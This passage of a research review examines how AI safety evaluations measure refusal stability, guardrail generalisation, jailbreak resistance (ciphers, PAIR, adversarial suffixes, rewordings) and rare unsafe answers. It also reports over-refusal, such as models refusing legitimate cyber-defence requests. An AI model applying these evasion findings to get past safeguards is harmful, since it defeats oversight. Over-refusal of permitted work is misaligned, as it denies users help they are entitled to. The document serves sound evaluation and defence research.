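The hundredfold gap between Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B also depends heavily on the threshold. Their mean indices differ by only 0.067, but the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's mean and far above Qwen's. If each model's scores roughly follow a bell curve with the spread that the paper reports, a threshold of 0.70 would give Confusion Rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. Mistral's rate would then be only about four times as high, so comparing the means is safer than comparing the rates.

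The data also have weaknesses. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose for paraphrases, and one method of producing them was to soften or harden keywords, which can change how dangerous a request is. The filters also selected prompts with moderate risk scores (0.30 to 0.70), so the dataset probably contains some requests that a model could reasonably refuse. A model that answers a mild version of a request and refuses a harsher one may be responding sensibly to a real difference in risk.

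Keyword labelling could distort the results more, because refusals are so rare. The phrases counted as signs of refusal include "not allowed", which might well appear in a helpful answer about a topic such as tenants' rights. If 1% of Mistral 7B's answers were helpful but contained such a phrase, about a fifth of its 499 recorded refusals would be mislabelled. Models phrase their answers differently, so their refusal rates might not be so close if the labelling were more accurate.

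*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* also reports that Mistral 7B's Confusion Rate was highest, at 59.4%, for low-risk paraphrases that stayed close to the original prompt and used similar wording. The rate for high-risk paraphrases was 27.8%, but these percentages are based on only about 32 and 18 refusals, respectively. Low-risk paraphrases that used different words had a similar rate to the high-risk group, 27.3%, so the score may depend more on shared wording than on risk.

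The paper also gives scores for three OpenAI models. These scores are hard to interpret because the Confusion Index requires a model's token vectors, which OpenAI doesn't release.

### Newer models and typing errors

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes three newer commercial models, although their developers have since released stronger ones. It applied the 20 variations from *SORRY-Bench* to 17 model configurations and used that benchmark's judge. The table gives the share of requests that four of the models fulfilled.

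| Model | Original wording | Average of six writing styles | Highest of all 20 variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 26.1% (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 57.6% (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 58.5% (logical appeal) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 91.5% (misrepresentation) |

Changes in writing style barely affected the average for the three commercial models, as in the results of Zhou and colleagues. The highest rates for the two Claude models came from a persuasion technique, which adds an argument to the request rather than only rewording it. The paper reports averages for each variation but no union rate, so any number of flips could have occurred despite the small changes in the average.

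The levels in this table also depend on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled answers to the same original requests, it found 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers unsafe, 4.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 5.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Part of the difference may come from definitions. *SORRY-Bench* includes categories such as legal advice, which some developers allow, and its judge checks whether the model fulfilled the request, not whether the answer was dangerous.

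Misspellings are one of the six writing styles, so the averages don't isolate the effect of typing errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a small test of ordinary typing errors on three open models in *Latent Undertow*. The decision changed in 27 of 294 pairs of clean and mistyped harmful requests, 12 times to refusal and 15 times to compliance. Compliance therefore rose by a net three requests, or 1% of the pairs, even though 9% of the decisions changed. Most of the changes to compliance came from requests in which about half of the words contained an error, which is far more than a normal user would make.

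Studies of other tasks usually report only the net change. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Some of that loss came from typos that changed a question's meaning. The overall relative loss fell from 5.0% to 4.6% when the calculation included only items whose meaning a judge considered unchanged.

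When rewording a harmful prompt stops a model from refusing, the model does not always give a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced some of the words in harmful prompts that five Qwen3.5 models had refused. This removed 8% to 20% of the refusals, depending on the model. Yet the share of answers that a separate safety model labelled harmful changed by no more than 2.6 percentage points, and for the largest model it rose by 0.4 points.

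Models can also refuse harmless requests because of the words they contain. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that included terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The conversations weren't controlled rewordings of the same requests, so differences in content may account for some of the gap.

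### What a pass rate can estimate

Zhou and colleagues call the canonical prompt an optimistic estimator, but that depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In their data, it estimated how often a model fails on a randomly chosen wording fairly well. The canonical failure rate was within 5 percentage points of the five-wording average for every model. For both Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3, it was higher than the average, so the canonical test made them look slightly less safe than they were. This remains true without the indirect questions, the rewordings most likely to have softened the request.

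The canonical failure rate underestimates the share of requests with at least one unsafe wording (the union rate), because the union includes every canonical failure plus any from other wordings. The union rate was 1.3 times the canonical rate for DeepSeek-V3, 1.9 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.3 times for GPT-4o. Because the ratio varies this much, an evaluator can't correct a canonical score by multiplying it by a standard factor. A larger test set in a single wording wouldn't help either, because each new request would still have only one label.

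A canonical score also does not always predict the average well. On the original requests in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Qwen2.5-1.5B looked safer than the three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the 20 variations, however, it fulfilled 32.8% of the requests, while the commercial models fulfilled between 13.4% and 21.0%. Persuasion caused most of this reversal, raising the Qwen model's rate to 82.8%, but its rate was also higher than the commercial models' for plain writing styles. A canonical pass rate can stand in for an average only over wordings that get much the same response as the original, and an evaluator has to test some wordings to find out which ones do.

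## What stability scores miss and held-out tests catch

Testing several wordings of a request shows whether a model's decision depends on the wording, but not whether the decision is right. A program that gives every prompt the same refusal is perfectly stable, and an evaluator would have to include harmless requests to discover that it is useless. A program that helps with everything is just as stable, but has a pass rate of 0% on harmful requests.

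Some real systems come close to these extremes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which check requests before they reach a chatbot. A community version of LlamaGuard-7B let 99.4% of harmless prompts through but blocked only 4.5% of harmful ones. If a guardrail blocks 4.5% of a set of reworded requests, its mean majority share must be at least 0.955, because each request's majority share is at least the share of its wordings that get through.

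Other models refuse too many harmless requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3 out of 100 on the safety tests but answered only 20% of OR-Bench's prompts, which are safe but resemble harmful requests. GPT-oss-120B scored 98.2 and answered 15%. Yet both models answered more than 90% of the prompts in XSTest, so an evaluator who used XSTest as the only source of harmless prompts would have missed most of the over-refusal.

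### Edits that should change the answer

A good model should also change its decision when a small edit changes what the user is asking for. Evaluators can test this with contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts with similar wording but different right answers, like the earlier requests about poisoning a dog and keeping a dog away from poison. A test that only rewords prompts without changing their meaning contains no such pairs, so it can penalise a model for changing its decision but never for failing to change it.

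*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied two kinds of error in image classifiers. A classifier makes a sensitivity error when its decision changes although the right answer stays the same, and an invariance error when its decision stays the same although the right answer changes.

Preventing one kind of error can cause the other. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to give the same label to every image within distance ε of a given image, and the nearest image with a different correct label is at distance ε*. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier will make an invariance error on that nearest image. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still make sensitivity errors on images that are more than ε away but have the same correct label. When some of those images are also more than ε* away, no choice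 of ε rules out both errors.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a classifier of handwritten digits can be provably stable and still be wrong when a small edit changes the digit. The classifier's developers had proved that it would label at least 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed that the image now showed a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof was valid, but it treated the original label as correct even after the digit had changed.

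These experiments used small images, but the same conflict can arise with refusals if developers use an automatic measure to decide which prompts count as equivalent. A developer who trained a model to treat prompts with similar sentence vectors alike could end up teaching it to refuse both requests about the dog. The conflict disappears if every permitted change preserves the prompt's meaning, which people can check for a short list of rewordings.

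Automating that check is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that tracks meaning is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, any two inputs with the same right answer would be closer together than two inputs with different right answers. Someone could then classify every new input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving the input the label of the nearest example.

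### New prompts for guardrail models

The guardrail study shows what a held-out test can catch. Young used 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The best guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right about 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones:

- Overall accuracy: (1,300 × 91.0% + 145 × 33.8%) / 1,445 = 85.3%
- Gap: 91.0 − 33.8 = 57.2 percentage points

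The overall score hides most of the drop because only a tenth of the prompts were new. It isn't known which of the public prompts, if any, were in Qwen3Guard's training data, so the 57.2-point drop is not strictly a generalisation gap. Young suspects the model was overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

Rewording the public prompts might not have exposed the weakness. Many of them state a harmful aim openly, such as a request for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Any faithful rewording of that request still asks for help with hijacking computers, so a guardrail that recognised only openly harmful requests could block every version. The new prompts tend to sound professional, and the same guardrail could allow one in which a supposed vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database.

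Young kept the wording of the requests the same but put them into seven templates, which are the instructions surrounding a request. The table shows how much each guardrail's overall accuracy varied between templates, next to its accuracy on public and new prompts.

| Guardrail | Range across templates (points) | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.0 | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
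| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 1.2 | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 3.3 | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 6.8 | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 20.7 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |

The guardrail that was most stable across templates had the largest drop, so the table doesn't support Young's suggestion that this stability may indicate how well a guardrail generalises. Five models are too few to establish that more stable guardrails generalise worse. A steady average could also hide flips on individual prompts.

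The size of the drop depends partly on the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 32 points that has nothing to do with overfitting. One that blocked everything would improve by 32 points. Young recommends generalisation as the main measure of a guardrail, but ranking by this gap would favour strict ones. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, however. Its reported scores imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29–36% of the new ones labelled harmful.

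Some of those labels are doubtful. One group of ten borderline cases among the new prompts includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and the reported error rates imply that Young expected guardrails to block at least nine of the ten. Another prompt asks for a refund on an eight-month-old purchase despite the shop's returns policy, which poses little safety risk. Some of the drop therefore probably reflects disagreement about what a guardrail should block.

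The new prompts were useful because they came from a different source. If Young had instead held out a random half of the public prompts, both halves would have contained the same kinds of request, and Qwen3Guard would probably have scored about 91% on each.

### Stability under one kind of change

A model that is stable under one kind of change may be unstable under another. For each model and test, Deniz and colleagues subtracted the worst category score from the best. In the jailbreak tests, where the categories are different ways of disguising harmful requests, the difference averaged 47.0 percentage points. If two categories disguise the same requests, a 47-point difference means the model's decision changed on at least 47% of those requests.

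The average difference was only 13.6 points for changes of style, such as rewriting a text in Shakespearean English. However, the models in that test labelled the sentiment of texts, so the result is weak evidence about refusals. A best-to-worst difference also tends to grow with the number of categories. The standard deviation across jailbreak categories, which uses all the scores, averaged 17.8 points.

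Some models' scores vary much less than others' across the three jailbreak tests, where a higher score means more resistance. Jailbroken uses manipulative instructions and role play, among other techniques, and Cipher encodes the request. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the tested model's answers.

| Model | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
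| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 61.1 | 11.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash did well on both Jailbroken and Cipher but poorly on PAIR. Part of that drop may come from PAIR's search for a prompt that works, rather than from the kind of rewording it uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on all three. It averaged 99.5 over Jailbroken's ten categories, so if they were the same size, it scored at least 95 in each. The 47-point average difference must therefore come from other models, and an average over 121 models of widely varying size and quality is weak evidence of how large the difference is for the best ones.

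Models that resist jailbreaks well can also refuse many harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar jailbreak scores, but Qwen answered 43% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while Claude answered 81%. Across all the models, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with how often they answered harmless prompts.

#### Artificial and natural changes to images

Research on images raised a similar problem earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that withstand artificial changes, such as added noise, also cope with natural differences between photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models. Since more accurate models tend to do better on every test, they measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

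ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images. β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed images expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set usually score 70% on the changed images, a model that scores 80% on the standard set and 73% on the changed images has a ρ of 3 points.

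They then compared ρ on artificial changes with ρ on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. By contrast, ordinary held-out accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among models with no special robustness training, although every model did worse on the new photographs. Held-out scores don't always carry over this well. In the guardrail study, Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts but fifth of nine on the new ones.

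Taori and colleagues found exceptions. Models trained to resist attacks performed better than expected on small differences between neighbouring video frames. Training on artificially altered images also helped models recognise paintings and sculptures of familiar objects, as another group reported the same year.

A later study is more favourable to artificial tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. Average scores on artificially corrupted images correlated at 0.76 with scores on real images taken at night or in bad weather. The correlation was strong for snow (0.87) but weak for fog (0.35) and for artificial brightness changes compared with real night images (0.27). The study did not adjust for accuracy on clean images, so some of the correlation may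 arise because better models do better on both tests. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one.

Taori and colleagues cite some similar evidence for text from Belinkov and Bisk, who found that robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones. A test with computer-generated typing errors may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles real ones.

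### Rewordings are not a sample of real use

If an evaluator draws held-out requests at random from a defined population, such as all requests to a chatbot last month, the pass rate estimates how often the model behaves safely on that population. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Stability tests usually have no defined population of rewordings. Researchers choose five or 25 ways to reword a request, but they have no list of all possible wordings to sample at random.

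The average therefore depends on the mix of rewordings the researchers choose. Suppose typing errors flip a model's decision on 2% of requests and translation flips it on 20%. A test with equal numbers of each gives a flip rate of 11%. If only 5% of the reworded requests a service receives are translations and the rest contain typing errors, the rate for its users is 2.9%. Testing more rewordings in the same equal proportions would make the 11% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.9%.

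This objection matters less for the union rate when the concern is misuse, because an unsafe answer shows that at least one wording works, however rare. The objection also applies to many held-out tests. For example, the 145 new prompts in the guardrail study were written to test particular styles of attack, not sampled from real requests. An evaluator with access to a service's records could address the problem for both kinds of test by sampling real requests and grouping those that ask for the same thing.

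### Testing harmful and harmless neighbours together

Evaluators without such records can still test whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, designed a test of this kind to check repairs to a model's safety behaviour. They began with 400 cases in which a model had given real help with a harmful request, 50 for each of eight open models. A language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each request, making 30 prompts in total:

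- The original harmful request.
- Nineteen harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, one change of capitals, and three versions with spelling or grammatical errors.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- Five harmless prompts that reuse its harmful words.

The test gives two scores: the share of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses and the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses everything scores 100% and 0%, and one that always complies scores 0% and 100%, so neither can pass even though both are stable.

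Canesse and colleagues used the test to compare four steering methods, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs to make it refuse harmful requests. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% |

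AdaSteer and AST look equally good on the harmful prompts, but AST also made the model refuse most of the harmless ones. A general test of ability could easily miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.5 percentage points, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless neighbours by 22 points.

The harmful score is an average, so it should be reported with a union rate, the share of original requests with at least one failure. With AST, the model failed to refuse about 129 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, and those failures could have come from as few as seven of the 50 original requests or from all 50.

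The scores also depend on which model writes the neighbours. When Canesse and colleagues replaced Mistral Large with GPT-4o and kept the same instructions, some scores changed by about 10 points, although the overall ranking of the methods stayed the same. The test is therefore better for comparing repairs than for estimating how often a model will fail in use, and they say it isn't meant to certify broad robustness. Each set of neighbours also starts from a known failure, so testing whether a model detects an unfamiliar kind of harmful request, such as the vendor's question, still requires held-out prompts from a new source.

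## Forecasting and bounding rare unsafe answers

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to any harmful request once in 100,000 runs. An evaluator who tests 300 requests in five wordings collects 1,500 answers and has a 98.5% chance of finding nothing wrong. In that case, the model's measured pass rate is 100%, its union rate is zero and it has no flips. If its users send a million harmful requests, it will give about ten unsafe answers.

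A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. A model that fails each independent trial with probability p passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this is 5% when p is about 1%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

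A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 requests, by the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average number of failures in a batch of that size is one, but some batches contain several and others contain none.

Near-perfect scores can also hide large differences. In a million requests, a model that is safe 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times, and one that is safe 99.999% fails ten times. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate on the tasks tested.

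These calculations assume independent requests, so they don't apply to many wordings of one request, where failures cluster. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the chance of n failure-free tasks and similarly excludes long conversations and tool use, because each task in them depends on the ones before it.

### Replaying real conversations

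The most direct way to estimate a low failure rate is to run the model on a very large sample of real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used another model to label any misbehaviour. After the release, they labelled real conversations the same way and compared the two rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

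The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

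For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

Even large samples will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

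### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A single refusal doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same prompt every time or only 99% of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore use the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows a given behaviour. They measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as a test includes more prompts, then extrapolate that trend to a much larger deployment.

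If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, there are three ways to express the risk from n prompts:

- Worst-query risk: maxᵢ pᵢ. This is how often the most effective prompt works.
- Behaviour frequency: the share of prompts for which pᵢ exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. This is how common reliably effective prompts are.
- Aggregate risk: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ). This is the chance of at least one unsafe answer if the model answers each prompt once.

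The three measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

#### Fitting the tail

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
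3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the highest of n prompts. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel distribution by analogy with how training loss falls as developers use more computing power, which is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

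Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points alone. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies ln p by the same factor, which is 2/3 here because 0.1% is 10⁻³ and 1% is 10⁻². The next two values are 10⁻¹·³³ and 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹, so the forecast for the most effective prompt is 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000, compared with 1% in the test.

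#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. In most of the experiments, the behaviour they measured was producing one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

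Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true risk. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the worst-query risk forecasts were that close. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. But most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points.

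For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

A test for one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

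All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption by design, because one model wrote both sets. Real attackers change their prompts after a refusal and share the ones that work, so a forecast based on last month's prompts could be much too low. The fit also depends on only ten scores, and a few unusual prompts can change the slope of the line. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of requests would go well beyond what anyone has checked.

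In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts from the vocabularies of different models and estimated how often the prompts caused extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially depending on which vocabulary the prompts came from, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for real use. They didn't test refusals, but the same caution applies to a rate of unsafe answers.

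### Measuring very small probabilities

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, sample k answers from that version, and correct for how much likelier it was to write them:

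estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × P(x | original model) / P(x | unsafe version),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times more likely than before. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, and each is weighted by 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling with 500 answers would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

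Angell and colleagues also used plain sampling to show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. The table gives the share of 313 undisguised harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
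| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, at random, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but not necessarily on other models'. Someone should read the flagged answers before drawing conclusions from the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B.

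Rewording a request can change these small probabilities enormously. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite. For a question about belittling someone because of their gender, it rose from practically zero to 0.15%. An evaluator who ran each wording five times would detect the first increase about 65% of the time, but would miss the second more than 99% of the time. A model can therefore have a low flip rate even when rewording greatly changes risks that matter only when many people ask.

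The estimates for 30% of the wordings gave close forecasts of the worst risk among the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request must have had wordings in both groups. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new requests.

### Confidence intervals and sound lower bounds

A forecast can be wrong by any amount, whereas a confidence interval has a known error rate if its assumptions hold. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard choice for counts of failures. Given x failures in n independent trials, its limits are:

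- Lower limit: the failure rate at which the chance of x or more failures is α/2.
- Upper limit: the failure rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is α/2.

With α = 5%, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For one failure in 300 trials, the interval runs from 0.008% to 1.8%. With no failures in n trials, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 1.2% for 300 trials. The earlier figure of about 1% is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side.

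The interval covers only what varied at random between the trials. If an evaluator runs one prompt 300 times, the 1.2% limit applies only to that exact wording at those settings. If the evaluator draws 300 requests at random from a service's records, the limit applies to the requests in those records. The limit doesn't apply if the 300 trials are 60 requests in five wordings each, because answers to different wordings of the same request are not independent.

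An evaluator could use the same interval for paraphrases by using a program to generate 300 random paraphrases of one request. If the judge rated all 300 answers safe, the model's failure rate on that program's paraphrases of the request would probably be below 1.2%. This would not limit the risk from the worst paraphrase, because a model that rarely fails under random changes can still fail on an input found by deliberate search, as Ford and colleagues showed for images. The 1.2% limit also covers only unsafe answers that the judge can detect. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe answers, the limit rises to 1.5%.

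When no failures are observed, the lower limit on the probability of an unsafe answer is zero, which is uninformative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) raises this limit by searching for unsafe answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate it exactly. If a search finds two different unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the chance of an unsafe answer to that prompt is at least 0.0003.

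The search treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It explores likely branches first, favouring those where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. Once a partial answer counts as harmful, every continuation counts too, so the algorithm adds the whole branch's probability to the total without searching it further. A poor search finds fewer unsafe answers and gives a lower total, but the total never exceeds the true probability. It is therefore a valid lower bound and, unlike a confidence interval, has no error rate.

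For one request about explosives, ordinary sampling of Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 found no harmful answers within a small budget, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a harmful answer was 0% to about 5%. With the same budget, Nazeri and colleagues proved that this chance was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. A rate that low would hardly matter even over billions of requests.

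The judge in these two tests was a list of three terms, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful, even if the rest was useless. The bounds are sound for that definition of harm. They apply only to one exact prompt, so they account for the randomness of sampling but not for any rewording. A lower bound can prove that a model sometimes gives an unsafe answer, but supporting a claim that it rarely does would require an upper bound.

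### Smoothing by majority vote

Developers can also change the system so that a guarantee becomes easier to prove. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a majority vote to a language model. It makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The system then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

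Suppose each copy independently has a 0.8 chance of a safe result. With five copies, the vote is safe if at least three results are:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94.

The vote raises the chance of a safe result from 80% to 94%, but it requires running the model five times. Voting also makes the more likely result even more likely when that result is unsafe. If each copy had only a 40% chance of being safe, the vote would lower that chance to 32%.

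#### The original certificate

Robey and colleagues designed their certificate, or mathematical guarantee, for adversarial suffixes. These are often nonsensical strings of characters that an attack program adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. The suffixes are fragile, and on two open models, changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

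The certificate assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and always works if fewer do. The chance that one copy is safe is then the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. For a prompt of m characters, with s of them in the suffix and M changed at random, it is

α = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and s.

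C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes and k = 8, α is 86%. A vote of five copies is then safe 98% of the time.

#### The relaxed certificate

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two older open models with 7 billion parameters each. The success rate of the attacks declined gradually as more characters changed, and didn't drop to zero at any particular number. For random replacements in suffixes on Llama 2, the curve that fitted best was

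success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%.

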